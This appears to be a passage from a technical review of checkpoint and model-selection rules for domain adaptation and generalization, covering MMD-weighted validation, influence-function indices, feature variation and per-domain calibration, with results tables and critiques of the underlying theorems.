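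Long and colleagues measured domain distances on two tasks, using the proxy A-distance. The distance was larger for an ordinary network's features than for the raw inputs, and they conclude that deep features can make both the classes and the domains easier to tell apart. This fits the suspicion that better ERM networks in the larger study separated the domains slightly more. The network with the MMD penalty had a smaller distance than the ordinary network and was more accurate on the target domain (68.5% against 61.6% on one task, 92.0% against 83.1% on the other). Ranking by smallest distance would have put these two networks in the right order, but it would have put the raw inputs ahead of both.

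Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2022) ran a much larger comparison of tuning rules in *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*. They trained models with ten adaptation algorithms, including DANN and MMD, on 31 pairs of source and target domains. For each algorithm and pair, they tried 100 hyperparameter settings and saved 20 checkpoints per run. They ran the whole search twice on 19 of the pairs, using features from a different layer each time, for a total of one million checkpoints. They then tested 35 variants of eight validators, which are scores for choosing a checkpoint without target labels.

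None of these validators is an MMD or a domain-classifier accuracy. The closest is deep embedded validation (DEV), which computes the loss on labelled source images and gives more weight to those that a domain classifier assigns a higher probability of coming from the target domain. Musgrave and colleagues introduced DEVN, a version with normalized weights, because DEV's scores can become extremely large.

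They judged the validators by a weighted Spearman correlation, which gives more weight to checkpoints with the highest scores or accuracies. On one task, the entropy of predictions had an ordinary correlation with accuracy of 84.5 (100 is perfect) but a weighted one of 24.7, because checkpoints with accuracies from 40% to 70% had almost the same score. The ordinary correlations of Vedantam and colleagues may hide similar problems. The table shows the best variant of each of five validators, averaged over 18 tasks with images of office and household objects.

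| Validator | Weighted correlation with target accuracy |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out source images | 86.7 |
| DEVN | 81.2 |
| ClassAMI (agreement between predicted classes and clusters of features) | 75.9 |
| Entropy of predictions | 47.0 |
| DEV | 30.1 |

Plain source accuracy was the best criterion here, and weighting it with a domain classifier did not improve it. Entropy on unlabelled target images alone scored 44.4, much worse than source accuracy. It was also worse on VLCS and PACS, but by a smaller margin.

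Source accuracy was a poor criterion for choosing models on DomainNet126, a larger collection of clip art, paintings, photographs and sketches. It ranked most checkpoints correctly, but it put the unadapted model first on the two tasks that Musgrave and colleagues plotted. For the MMD algorithm, choosing by source accuracy gave an average target accuracy of 50.3% over the 12 tasks, the same as without adaptation, while choosing with target labels gave 56.2%.

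A discrepancy score might have helped in this case. The unadapted model had not been trained to bring the two domains together, so its discrepancy would probably have been higher than that of the adapted models. A rule that combined discrepancy with source accuracy could therefore have avoided choosing it. Musgrave and colleagues did not test such a rule.

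## Adding MMD to the validation loss: a test with twelve training algorithms

Vedantam and colleagues found that MMD was most useful as a supplement to validation error when they fitted the weights to test errors, which a developer does not have. Lyu, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *A principled approach to model validation in domain generalization*, fixed the weights in advance and measured MMD between the training domains only, so a developer can apply their rule without data from the test domain.

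### The score and the filter

The rule chooses among checkpoints, the copies of a network saved at intervals during training. On held-out data from the training domains, the developer computes each checkpoint's cross-entropy loss and the MMD between the domains' features, then picks the checkpoint with the lowest value of

$$\text{score}=0.8\times\text{cross-entropy}+0.2\times\text{MMD}.$$

Suppose one checkpoint has a cross-entropy of 0.30 and an MMD of 0.20, and another has 0.33 and 0.05. Their scores are 0.280 and 0.274, so the rule picks the second checkpoint, although that checkpoint fits the labels less well. In general, the rule picks a checkpoint whose cross-entropy is 0.01 higher if its MMD is more than 0.04 lower.

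Lyu and colleagues use MMD because it is widely accepted, but acknowledge that it may not be the best measure of discrepancy. The weight of 0.2 is a heuristic, chosen because they think classification matters more. They set a second parameter, which rescales the cross-entropy, to 1 because they found that the two losses were similar in size when training was stable. But MMD changes when a network's features are rescaled, so the same weights can trade off the two losses differently in different networks.

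They also report, without figures, that the rule performs about equally well with any MMD weight from 0.1 to 0.3. As the weight increases over that range, the fall in MMD needed to offset a 0.01 rise in cross-entropy drops from 0.09 to 0.023. This large change made little difference, possibly because the MMD term rarely decided which checkpoint was selected.

Before computing the scores, the developer sorts the checkpoints of each training run by cross-entropy and keeps only those between the 5th and 50th percentiles. The stated reason is that classification error should be neither too small nor too large. In the experiments, a run had about 50 checkpoints on VLCS and about 17 on PACS and Colored MNIST, so the lower limit removes two or three of the best-fitting checkpoints from a VLCS run and at most one from a run on the other datasets. Because the percentiles are computed separately for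 each run, a badly trained run still contributes checkpoints with a high loss.

### What the theorem proves

Lyu and colleagues derive the need for both terms from a theorem. Let $f$ be a feature extractor, $g$ a classifier on top of it, and $C(f,g)$ the classification risk (average loss) in the training domains. Let $D(f)$ be the discrepancy between the training domains and the unseen domain, computed on the joint distribution of labels and features. For a fixed classifier $g$, they define

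$$T(\Delta)=\min_f D(f)\quad\text{subject to}\quad C(f,g)\le\Delta .$$

$T(\Delta)$ is the lowest discrepancy that any feature extractor can reach while keeping its risk at or below $\Delta$. According to the theorem, $T$ is non-increasing and convex in $\Delta$ if the discrepancy measure is convex, as the Kullback–Leibler divergence is.

$T$ never increases, because a higher limit on the risk allows every feature extractor that a lower limit allowed, so the minimum of $D$ can only fall or stay the same. This argument doesn't depend on what $D$ measures and would also work if $D$ were the network's size in memory. It doesn't establish a trade-off, because $T$ can be flat. For example, if shape predicts the label perfectly in every domain and the classes are equally common everywhere, a feature extractor that keeps only shape has zero risk and zero discrepancy, so $T$ is zero for every $\Delta$.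 Lyu and colleagues write that it is impossible to minimize risk and discrepancy at once, which is stronger than what they prove.

The proof that $T$ is convex takes the best feature extractors for two different risk limits and mixes the resulting distributions of inputs and features in the proportions $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$. It then treats the mixture as the output of a third feature extractor, which would have to be random, giving the same image one set of features with probability $\lambda$ and another set otherwise. Random encoders are normal in rate-distortion theory, the theory of lossy compression from which the proof comes, but the networks in the experiments are not random in this way. With finitely many possible images and feature values, there are only finitely many deterministic feature extractors. Without random extractors, $T$ is then either flat or falls in steps, and in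 the second case it isn't convex.

Even where the theorem holds, it gives the rule little support, because $D(f)$ compares the training domains with the unseen domain, while the rule compares the training domains with each other. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that developers usually have to approximate $D(f)$ this way. But the bound by Albuquerque and colleagues has a separate term for the distance to the unseen domain, which can be large even when the training domains are close together.

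Unlike the rule's MMD, $D(f)$ also takes the labels into account. Suppose the unseen domain is the second hospital in the earlier example, where 90% of patients are ill, compared with 50% in the first. The total variation distance between the two hospitals' joint distributions is 0.4 whether the features copy the label or are the same for every patient, because the label proportions differ in both cases. $D(f)$ therefore gives no reason to prefer the useless constant features, whereas a discrepancy computed from features alone favors them, as that example showed.

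The theorem fixes one classifier $g$, but each candidate network has its own, so the candidates need not lie on a single curve. Most importantly, $T$ gives no information about the error in the unseen domain. It cannot show which balance of risk and discrepancy generalizes best, so it does not justify the weight of 0.2 or the limits at the 5th and 50th percentiles.

### Results on PACS, VLCS and Colored MNIST

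Lyu and colleagues tested the rule with 12 of DomainBed's training algorithms. For each algorithm and test domain, they trained networks with 20 random hyperparameter settings for 5,000 steps. They compared the network selected using the rule with the one selected using training-domain validation. They averaged the results for PACS and VLCS over four test domains. For Colored MNIST, they used only the hardest test domain, where colour matches the label in 10% of images.

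Four of the algorithms have not been described yet. Fish aligns the gradients of the loss across domains, MTL gives the classifier information about each domain's distribution, RSC suppresses the features that a network relies on most, and SagNet reduces reliance on image style. Each cell gives the test accuracy (%), first with training-domain validation and then with the new rule.

| Algorithm | PACS | VLCS | Colored MNIST |
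|---|---|---|---|
| Fish | 84.6 → 82.0 | 79.4 → 77.5 | 10.0 → 9.7 |
| IRM | 84.9 → 85.3 | 76.0 → 79.2 | 10.0 → 10.9 |
| Group DRO | 84.2 → 84.3 | 78.1 → 79.6 | 10.2 → 12.6 |
| Mixup | 83.3 → 85.3 | 77.4 → 77.6 | 10.4 → 10.3 |
| CORAL | 85.1 → 84.9 | 76.8 → 78.8 | 9.7 → 11.2 |
| MMD | 83.6 → 85.0 | 78.5 → 78.0 | 10.4 → 9.9 |
| DANN | 84.6 → 84.9 | 77.8 → 78.5 | 10.0 → 11.1 |
| C-DANN | 86.4 → 82.0 | 79.2 → 80.3 | 9.9 → 10.2 |
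| MTL | 83.0 → 84.2 | 77.3 → 78.2 | 10.5 → 11.5 |
| V-REx | 84.5 → 84.2 | 76.4 → 78.6 | 10.2 → 15.6 |
| RSC | 85.2 → 81.3 | 78.6 → 76.1 | 10.2 → 13.8 |
| SagNet | 83.7 → 85.1 | 80.5 → 79.3 | 10.4 → 10.5 |
| Average | 84.4 → 84.0 | 78.0 → 78.5 | 10.2 → 11.4 |
| Algorithms that improve | 7 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 9 of 12 |

Lyu and colleagues report the wins but not the averages. On PACS, adding MMD improves seven of the twelve algorithms but lowers the average result, because the seven gains average 1.0 point and the five losses average 2.3. The largest loss is 4.4 points, for C-DANN, which had the best result under training-domain validation. RSC loses 3.9 points. On VLCS, the largest gain is 3.2 points, for IRM, and the largest loss is 2.5 points, for RSC.

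The largest gain is V-REx's 5.4 points on Colored MNIST, but it hardly matters in practice. Even with the gain, the V-REx model scores 15.6%, while a model that ignored the image and always gave the same answer would score about 50%. A model that always follows colour scores 10%, and one that went against colour on a random 7% of images would score 15.6%. Both selection methods therefore chose networks that rely almost entirely on colour.

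As before, a model that uses only colour and one that uses only shape both have an MMD of zero. The best-fitting colour model has an average cross-entropy of 0.42, compared with 0.56 for shape and 0.69 for a constant output. Their scores are 0.34, 0.45 and 0.55, so the rule picks colour. The MMD term cannot change this order at any weight below 1, so the small gains on Colored MNIST probably come from another part of the rule or from chance.

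### What the comparison leaves unseparated

The new rule replaces the accuracy used in training-domain validation with cross-entropy, filters the checkpoints by percentile, and adds MMD. Lyu and colleagues made all three changes together, so a gain could come from any of them. Cross-entropy, for example, penalizes confident mistakes more than unsure ones, which accuracy does not, and might choose better checkpoints on its own. Repeating the selection with cross-entropy alone, and again with cross-entropy and the filter but no MMD, would have isolated the effect of MMD without training any more networks.

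Lyu and colleagues give no error bars, although Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had repeated their study three times to obtain them. The spread across algorithms allows a rough check. The average change is −0.4 points on PACS (standard error 0.6), +0.5 on VLCS (0.5), and +1.3 on Colored MNIST (0.5). Only the change on Colored MNIST is clearly different from zero, and all the models fail on that dataset. The win counts are also weak evidence. If each algorithm had an even chance of improving, at least seven of 12 would improve 39% of the time, at least eight 19% of the time, and at least nine 7% of the time.

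Retraining the same model can change its accuracy by similar amounts. In *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, Zaveri (2026) retrained networks with the same settings but different random seeds. The median standard deviation of accuracy in a single test domain was 2.3 points on Terra Incognita and 1.2 on SVIRO, an image collection with ten domains. If the domains vary independently, two retrained models would typically differ by 0.8 to 1.6 points in their average over four domains. Of the 24 differences on PACS and VLCS in the table, 15 are smaller than 1.6 points. Zaveri used other datasets and only 200 training steps, so this is only a rough guide to the noise in Lyu and colleagues' experiments.

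The most serious omission from the 12 algorithms is ERM. In DomainBed's own runs, ERM averaged 85.7% on PACS, higher than any of the 12 algorithms with the new rule, and 77.4% on VLCS, lower than most of them. The comparison is loose because the runs were separate. The results don't show whether the rule would help a developer who has trained only ERM models.

Lyu and colleagues say that their method has no automatic way to set the weights and that the best weights may differ between datasets, since domain discrepancies do. They found that the rule works about equally well with weights from 0.1 to 0.3, but this finding came from the same experiments, so it does not show that those weights would suit a new dataset.

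### Selecting by the whole training loss

Albuquerque and colleagues had already used a combined score in 2019. Their training algorithm, G2DM, trains one domain classifier for each training domain to recognize that domain's images, and trains the features to make these classifiers fail. They decided when to stop training using either the accuracy or the whole training loss, including the domain classifiers' part, on held-out data from the training domains of PACS. They also reported results for stopping at the best accuracy in the unseen domain.

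| Stopping criterion | G2DM with AlexNet, accuracy (%) | G2DM with ResNet-18, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out accuracy | 65.56 | 81.10 |
| Held-out training loss | 68.82 | 81.16 |
| Accuracy in the unseen domain | 73.45 | 83.34 |

With AlexNet, an older and weaker network, selecting by the whole training loss raised accuracy by 3.3 points, with about two thirds of the gain coming from the art-painting domain. With ResNet-18, the gain almost disappeared. The design has the same gap as Lyu and colleagues' because the training loss both replaces accuracy with cross-entropy and adds a discrepancy. JiGen, an algorithm trained to solve jigsaw puzzles alongside the main task, has no discrepancy term in its training loss. Selecting by that loss still raised its accuracy with ResNet-18 from 79.20% to 79.69%, a larger gain than G2DM's.

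G2DM's loss also depends on domain classifiers trained against the features, and such classifiers can miss information about the domain. Lyu and colleagues point out that neither the G2DM paper nor its code makes clear how Albuquerque and colleagues balanced the two parts of the loss during selection. Computing MMD separately and stating the weights avoids both problems.

### Controls and fresh datasets in later work

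Nobody appears to have published a replication of the rule by Lyu and colleagues. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*, mention the rule without testing it, but their experiments include the kind of control that Lyu and colleagues' test lacks. They keep the checkpoints whose validation accuracy is within half a point of the run's best, then rank these by how good their predicted probabilities are on the training domains. To separate the effect of the filter from that of the ranking, they also picked a checkpoint at random from those that passed the filter.

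Liu and colleagues developed their rule on 180 PACS runs, using validation data only. On these runs, choosing the model with the highest validation accuracy gave a test accuracy of 80.73%. The filter with their ranking gave 80.55%, and the filter with a random pick gave 80.40%. Ranking added about 0.15 points over a random pick, but neither version matched the test accuracy from choosing by validation accuracy alone. A similar random pick between the 5th and 50th percentiles would show how much the MMD score adds to the filter of Lyu and colleagues.

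Zaveri tested a rule with the same two-step structure. The rule keeps the 16 of 64 hyperparameter settings with the highest validation accuracy, then picks the one with the best cross-domain score, which is the average accuracy on held-out training domains minus its standard deviation across them. Zaveri developed the rule on VLCS and Office-Home, then applied it unchanged to the 14 test domains of Terra Incognita and SVIRO. Compared with choosing by validation accuracy alone, it changed test accuracy by +0.1 points (95% interval −0.7 to +1.0), with higher accuracy in five domains and lower accuracy in nine. In all 14, the chosen setting had a better cross-domain score than the setting with the highest validation accuracy.

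The rule lost mostly when it picked settings far down the validation ranking. It won five times and lost three when it picked a setting ranked 2nd to 8th by validation accuracy, but lost all six times when it picked one ranked 9th to 16th. Zaveri made this split after seeing the results, so it is only suggestive. If the pattern holds more widely, the filter of Lyu and colleagues is too loose, since it admits checkpoints down to the middle of each run's ranking.

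Zaveri also tried choosing a rule on some datasets for use on another, as a developer might do to set the weight of MMD. He chose the best of ten rules, plain validation accuracy and nine alternatives, on three datasets and applied it to the fourth, repeating this for each dataset. On average, this lowered accuracy by 0.4 points compared with selecting by plain validation accuracy, mainly because of a 1.9-point loss on VLCS.

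Napoli and White (2025), in *Clustering-Based Validation Splits for Model Selection Under Domain Shift*, cluster the available data to form the training and validation sets, and report that the MMD between the two sets correlates well with accuracy in the test domain. This MMD is a property of the data split, so the correlation doesn't show whether, among networks trained on the same data, those with a lower MMD between domains generalize better.

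## Selection rules that measure invariance in other ways

Lyu and colleagues kept the usual loss on held-out data and added a measure of invariance, the MMD between training domains. Other researchers have paired accuracy or loss with other measures of invariance. They have a wide choice because a selection criterion need not be something that training can optimize, as Yu and colleagues point out in a 2024 survey. Yu and colleagues also describe model selection as crucial but seldom investigated.

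Between 2021 and 2022, four papers proposed five such measures: the information that the domain adds about the label, each domain's influence on the last layer, the variation of individual features, calibration in every domain, and a score that combines the loss with two penalties.

### Conditional mutual information between domain and label

By the definition of invariance, anyone who knows the model's prediction should learn nothing more about the label from the domain. Conditional mutual information turns this into a number. Let $e$ be the domain, $y$ the label and $\hat y$ the prediction, and let $H$ be the entropy, which measures the remaining uncertainty. Then

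$$I(e;y\mid\hat y)=H(y\mid\hat y)-H(y\mid\hat y,e).$$

On Colored MNIST, the colour rule's prediction is right 80% of the time in one training domain and 90% in the other, or 85% overall. The label's entropy given only the prediction is therefore 0.423 nats. Knowing the domain as well lowers the average entropy to 0.413 nats, a difference of 0.010. For the shape rule, which is right 75% of the time in both domains, the difference is zero.

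Unlike the earlier measures, this one doesn't change when a model's outputs are rescaled, because it depends only on which examples share a prediction. It also handles class proportions that differ between domains. In the example where 50% of patients are ill in one hospital and 90% in the other, the measure is zero for a model that always predicts the true label and 0.10 for a model that gives every patient the same diagnosis. MMD and the domain classifier rank these two models in the opposite order.

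When all domains have the same class proportions, a constant prediction also has a value of zero, so a developer needs to check accuracy as well. Like the IRM penalty, the value also falls to zero on training images that a network has memorized, so the developer needs to compute it on held-out images.

Ye and colleagues tested the measure in an appendix to *Out-of-Distribution Generalization Analysis via Influence Function*. They trained Colored MNIST networks with V-REx and IRM, 50 for each of four penalty weights from 0 to 1,000. In this problem they could compute the measure's true value, and its correlation with worst-domain accuracy was −0.99 for both algorithms. When they estimated the value from samples, using published code from 2017, the correlations weakened to −0.08 for V-REx and −0.12 for IRM.

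They concluded that the difficulty of estimation limits the measure's usefulness. Small-sample arithmetic supports this. When a developer sorts a model's outputs into bins and counts labels and domains in each bin, random variation makes the estimate positive even for a perfectly invariant model, by about $B/(2n)$ for $B$ bins, $n$ images, two classes and two domains. With 1,000 images and two possible predictions, this error is 0.001, a tenth of colour's true value. With 20 bins it is 0.010, equal to colour's true value.

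The experiment may still exaggerate the problem. The code uses a conditional independence test, which is designed to detect whether two variables are related, not to measure how strongly. Ye and colleagues mention a method for estimating the quantity itself, but their figures come from the test. With two classes, a developer could also use the predicted class as $\hat y$ and estimate the quantity by counting examples. The number of cells to count grows with the square of the number of classes, so this becomes unreliable when there are many classes.

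### How far each domain would pull the last layer

The main proposal in the same paper starts from the influence function, a tool from robust statistics that estimates how a fitted model would change if one example counted slightly more. Ye and colleagues apply it to a whole domain and only to the weights $\gamma$ of the last layer. With $\ell_e$ the loss in domain $e$ and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the training objective with respect to $\gamma$, the influence of the domain and the resulting index are

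$$\text{IF}_e=-H^{-1}\nabla_\gamma \ell_e,\qquad \text{index}=\ln\big\|\text{Cov}_e(\text{IF}_e)\big\|_2 .$$

The norm is the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix. If all domains would change the last layer's weights in the same way, the covariance is zero and the index is minus infinity. Restricting the calculation to the last layer made it up to 2,000 times faster. Ye and colleagues argue that this restriction also makes the index more informative, because the last layer shows which features the model uses.

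In a model with one feature, coded $+1$ or $-1$, a last-layer weight $w$ and squared loss, the slope of the loss in domain $e$ is $2(w-m_e)$, where $m_e$ is again the average product of feature and label. The second derivative is 2, so domain $e$ pulls the weight by $m_e-w$. The variance of this pull across domains is the variance of $m_e$, which is 0.01 for colour and zero for shape at any value of $w$. An overconfident last layer therefore does not distort the index in this example, although it does distort the IRM penalty.

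Rescaling the features distorts the index. Doubling the feature and halving the weight leaves every prediction unchanged but divides the variance by four. Ye and colleagues provide a baseline that largely corrects this. They pool the data, split them at random into artificial domains, and recompute the index for the same model. Rescaling changes both values equally, so their difference stays the same. With 500 images per domain, sampling error alone produces a variance of about 0.0005 for colour, far below the true 0.01. For shape, the real and shuffled values would be about equal.

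The index also does not fall to zero for a network that has memorized its training set, because the slopes and the second derivatives both shrink. For the earlier network with margins of 8 and 10, whose V-REx penalty was almost zero, the variance of the pull is 0.74 if the network uses one feature. But this number reflects the difference in margins, not whether the feature is spurious.

#### Tests on Colored MNIST and VLCS

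Ye and colleagues ran the main test on Colored MNIST with IRM and V-REx, using five penalty weights from 0 to 1,000 and 400 networks per weight. They ran it with two training domains and again with five. For V-REx, the correlation between the index and worst-domain accuracy was about −0.97 with two domains and −0.98 with five. For IRM, it was about −0.84 and −0.95.

Part of the result for IRM may come from the formula itself, because $H$ includes the second derivatives of the penalty. In the one-feature example, the second derivative for the shape model is 2 under ERM and $2+2\lambda$ under IRM with penalty weight $\lambda$, so a weight of 1,000 lowers the index by 13.8 for the same network and data. Larger weights also gave better worst-domain accuracy in this problem, so the index would have correlated with accuracy even if it contained no information about the features. Using the second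 derivatives of the ordinary loss for every candidate would remove this effect.

On VLCS, where the IRM penalty favoured badly trained IRM models, the index did much better than the penalty. The table gives the index's average over 12 runs per algorithm. The last two rows show Spearman's rank correlation over the four algorithms, where $+1$ means the value ranks them in the same order as worst-domain accuracy.

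| | Without Caltech101 | Without LabelMe | Without SUN09 | Without VOC2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, index | 2.05 | 1.91 | 1.85 | 1.98 |
| Mixup, index | 2.70 | 2.44 | 2.58 | 2.88 |
| Group DRO, index | 3.34 | 4.85 | 5.09 | 5.17 |
| IRM, index | 8.18 | 6.83 | 7.62 | 8.13 |
| Rank correlation, low index | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Rank correlation, held-out accuracy | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

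Both the index and held-out accuracy rank IRM last every time, but held-out accuracy orders the algorithms better in three settings and equally well in the fourth. Choosing the algorithm with the lowest index would always select ERM, whose worst-domain accuracy is on average half a point lower than that of the algorithms chosen by held-out accuracy.

Ye and colleagues recommend instead that, after the accuracy check, the developer should test whether the index of the remaining models lies well above the shuffled baseline. Without SUN09, the index was well above the baseline for group DRO but not for ERM or Mixup, and group DRO had the lowest worst-domain accuracy of the three. Its held-out accuracy was also the lowest, so the index added no information to the ranking. Without Caltech101, all three algorithms were close to their baselines, and their accuracies were within 2.4 points of each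 other.

If an ERM model's index is close to its baseline, Ye and colleagues advise the developer to collect more varied domains instead of trying other algorithms. They supported this use with 501 ERM models trained on five Colored MNIST domains whose colour-flip rates ranged from identical to widely spread, and found a correlation of 0.99 between the index and the spread. This is good evidence that the index detects differences between domains, but not that it can rank models trained on one fixed set of domains.

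### Accuracy minus the variation of the features

Three of the same four researchers, working with others, developed a criterion that gives each model a single score. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, define the variation of a feature by comparing its distribution in every pair of domains, one class at a time, and taking the largest distance. The distance is the total variation distance. For each candidate, the developer averages the variation over all features in the last hidden layer to get $\mathcal V_f$, then selects the model with the highest

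$$\text{score}=\text{held-out accuracy}-r_0\,\mathcal V_f .$$

The weight $r_0$ is the standard deviation of accuracy divided by the standard deviation of variation. The developer computes both over only the candidates whose accuracy is within 10 points of the best, because a few failed models would otherwise dominate the standard deviations. The rule that adds MMD to the validation loss instead uses a fixed weight of 0.2.

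#### The theory behind the score

The theory assumes that the problem is learnable. Ye and colleagues define this in terms of informative features, which separate the classes well in every training domain. A problem is learnable if there is an "expansion function" $s$, continuous at zero with $s(0)=0$, such that any informative feature with variation $v$ in the training domains has variation at most $s(v)$ over all domains. If the last layer is also linear, the loss in the worst of all domains exceeds the loss in the worst training domain by at most a constant times $s(\mathcal V)$, where $\mathcal V$ is the largest variation of any normalized linear combination of the features.

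For Colored MNIST, the expansion function is a straight line. The variation of colour is 0.1 across the original training domains and 0.8 once the test domain is included, so the slope is 8. A developer cannot calculate this slope without knowing the test domain. In the earlier example with Gaussian features, the sum of the spurious features has zero variation in training and a large variation elsewhere, so no expansion function exists. The assumption that one exists therefore excludes this case and leaves it unsolved.

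To test whether real data meet the assumption, Ye and colleagues plotted about two million features from thousands of networks trained on Office-Home, a set of pictures of everyday objects. Some uninformative features hardly varied in the training domains but varied a lot in others. After removing features with an informativeness below 0.15, they could draw an expansion function. But for any finite set of features, such a function exists as long as every feature varies at least slightly in training, because the function can be as steep as necessary. The plot, which requires data from the test domain, therefore shows how steep the function is on Office-Home but does not show that the assumption holds.

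The score also departs from the theory by averaging over single features. Ye and colleagues give an example with labels of $\pm1$ and two features of variance 1. For positive labels, the features average $(4,4)$ in one domain and $(4,-4)$ in the other, and for negative labels the signs reverse. Within each class, the second feature's mean should then change sign between the domains, which makes its variation almost 1, not zero as they state. A correct example needs features that are each stable but whose relationship changes between domains. If two features have mean zero and variance 1 in both domains but a correlation of $+0.9$ in one and $-0.9$ in the other, each has zero variation, but their sum has a variance of 3.8 in the first domain and 0.2 in the second.

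Constant features also lower the average, because they have no variation. A network in which half the features are constant has half the average variation of the same network without them. Rescaling the features is less of a problem, since the total variation distance does not depend on scale. However, Ye and colleagues estimate the distributions by kernel density estimation, which spreads each data point over a chosen width. Their estimate of the distance therefore depends on scale unless that width adapts to the features' scale, as MMD's kernel width must.

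#### Results for the selected models

For each test domain in PACS, Office-Home and VLCS, Ye and colleagues trained 200 ResNet-50 networks with five algorithms and compared the network they selected using their score with the one that had the highest held-out accuracy.

| Collection | Test accuracy, selected by held-out accuracy (%) | Test accuracy, selected by accuracy minus variation (%) | Test domains: better / same / worse |
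|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 84.91 | 86.57 | 4 / 0 / 0 |
| Office-Home | 67.09 | 68.09 | 3 / 0 / 1 |
| VLCS | 75.69 | 76.32 | 2 / 2 / 0 |

The average gain over the 12 test domains is 1.1 points, with a standard error of 0.4. This is stronger evidence than there is for the MMD rule, whose average changes on PACS and VLCS were within one standard error of zero. Almost three quarters of the total gain comes from the art domains of PACS (3.5 points) and Office-Home (3.9) and from LabelMe (2.2). The domains within a collection share training data, so the 12 gains are not fully independent.

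Only 20 of the 200 networks in each pool came from ERM, so the experiment mostly tests how well the score chooses among networks trained with CORAL, Mixup, group DRO and IRM. It doesn't show how well the score would rank a pool of ERM networks.

The automatic weight $r_0$ has the drawback that two candidates always tie when they are the only ones and the more accurate one varies more. In that case, $r_0$ is exactly the difference in accuracy divided by the difference in variation. This happens on Colored MNIST, where the colour model has an accuracy of 0.85 and a variation of 0.10, and the shape model has an accuracy of 0.75 and a variation of 0. The weight $r_0$ is then 1, and both models score 0.75.

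A third candidate breaks the tie, even if it cannot win. If it has an accuracy of 0.80 and a variation of 0.10, $r_0$ falls to 0.87 and the colour model wins. If it has an accuracy of 0.75 and a variation of 0.05, $r_0$ rises to 1.15 and the shape model wins. In an appendix, Ye and colleagues report that on Colored MNIST, accuracy in unseen domains tended to be higher for models with lower variation and lower for models with higher validation accuracy. Whether variation or validation accuracy has more influence on the score depends on the pool of candidates.

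### Calibration in every training domain

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 90% of the patients given a 0.9 probability of illness are ill. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) proposes checking calibration separately in each training domain. If 85% of the patients given a 0.9 probability are ill in one hospital and 95% in another, the model probably relies on something whose relation to illness differs between the hospitals.

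Wald and colleagues prove that calibration in every domain and invariance are almost the same property, with the model's output as its only feature.

1. Suppose a model is calibrated in every domain. Among examples with output $\alpha$, the share of positive labels is then $\alpha$ in each domain, so it is the same in all of them. This is the condition for invariance.
2. Suppose instead that a model is invariant. Among examples with output $\alpha$, the share of positive labels is the same number $g(\alpha)$ in every domain. Replacing each output $\alpha$ by $g(\alpha)$ makes the model calibrated everywhere, and its squared error does not rise in any domain.

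Calibration has to hold for every output value, so errors of opposite sign cannot cancel as they can in the IRM penalty, which checks only one average per domain. Wald and colleagues measure calibration with the expected calibration error. For the two-bit problem with 10% noise, converting the outputs to probabilities gives the following values.

| Predictor | IRM penalty | Expected calibration error, mean of the two training domains | Squared error in the test domain |
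|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant (shape only) | 0 | 0 | 0.360 |
| ERM | 0.000014 | 0.011 | 0.607 |
| Extra solution, $v>0$ | 0 | 0.028 | 0.765 |

The calibration error orders the three predictors as their test errors do, while the IRM penalty puts the worst one level with the best.

Calibration, like the IRM penalty, requires many domains. Wald and colleagues prove that a linear classifier on Gaussian features that is calibrated in all training domains uses no spurious features if there are more than twice as many domains as spurious features, apart from degenerate cases. They consider this a motivation for the method and not a full justification, since it covers only linear models with unlimited data.

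#### Selecting by calibration error

A model that predicts the overall frequency of positive labels for every example is perfectly calibrated but useless. Wald and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the model with the lowest average calibration error among those whose held-out accuracy exceeds a threshold set by the developer. But on Colored MNIST, a threshold five points below the best accuracy would exclude the shape model.

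They trained 100 Colored MNIST networks with each of ERM, IRM and CLOvE, their own training method, and computed the average calibration error and the IRM penalty on held-out data from the training domains. The correlation with accuracy in the unseen domain was −0.92 for the calibration error and −0.59 for the IRM penalty. CLOvE trains for calibration and produced a third of the networks, so the strength of the correlation may depend on this mix. They also report that on Camelyon17, the tissue images from five hospitals, models with a lower calibration error in the training hospitals tended to be more accurate in the unseen one.

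The calibration error depends on the scale of a model's outputs. In Colored MNIST, an overconfident shape model that reports 90% confidence has an error of 0.15 in both domains, although it is invariant. The best-fitting colour model, which reports 85% confidence, has an error of only 0.05. The proof suggests fixing this by fitting one function $g$ to each candidate's pooled held-out data before measuring the error in each domain.

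Small samples can also inflate the measured calibration error. With 500 images per domain split evenly into ten groups, a perfectly calibrated model that is right about 75% of the time has a measured error of about 0.05 from chance alone, the same as colour's true error.

#### CLOvE and recalibration

CLOvE (Calibration Loss Over Environments) adds a calibration penalty for each training domain to the loss. Let $c_i$ be 1 if the prediction for example $i$ is right and 0 otherwise, let $r_i$ be the model's confidence, and let $k$ be a kernel. For a domain with $m$ examples, the penalty is

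$$\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j}(c_i-r_i)(c_j-r_j)\,k(r_i,r_j).$$

The kernel gives weight to pairs of examples with similar confidence. If the model is overconfident at some confidence level, the gaps there are mostly negative, so their products are mostly positive and the penalty rises. If the model is calibrated, the gaps average to zero. Given enough data, the sum of the penalties over domains is zero only if the model is calibrated in every domain.

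On Camelyon17, Wald and colleagues fine-tuned the top layers of trained networks with CLOvE. Average accuracy over four runs in the unseen hospital rose from 66.7% to 75.8% for ERM, from 72.4% to 80.0% for CORAL and from 70.9% to 74.0% for IRM. The accuracy of the original ERM networks had a standard deviation of 14.4 points between runs. Fine-tuning also used labelled images held out from the original training, so the original and fine-tuned networks did not learn from the same data.

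Recalibrating the finished ERM networks with isotonic regression on pooled held-out data raised their accuracy by 4.6 points, to 71.2%. Isotonic regression replaces each output with a non-decreasing function of that output. In a two-class problem, this can change the model's answers only by moving the threshold at which it switches from one to the other, so the gain did not come from better features. A developer should therefore recalibrate every candidate before comparing their accuracies, because a network with good features and a badly placed threshold may otherwise score lower than one with worse features.

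### Scoring the loss and two penalties together

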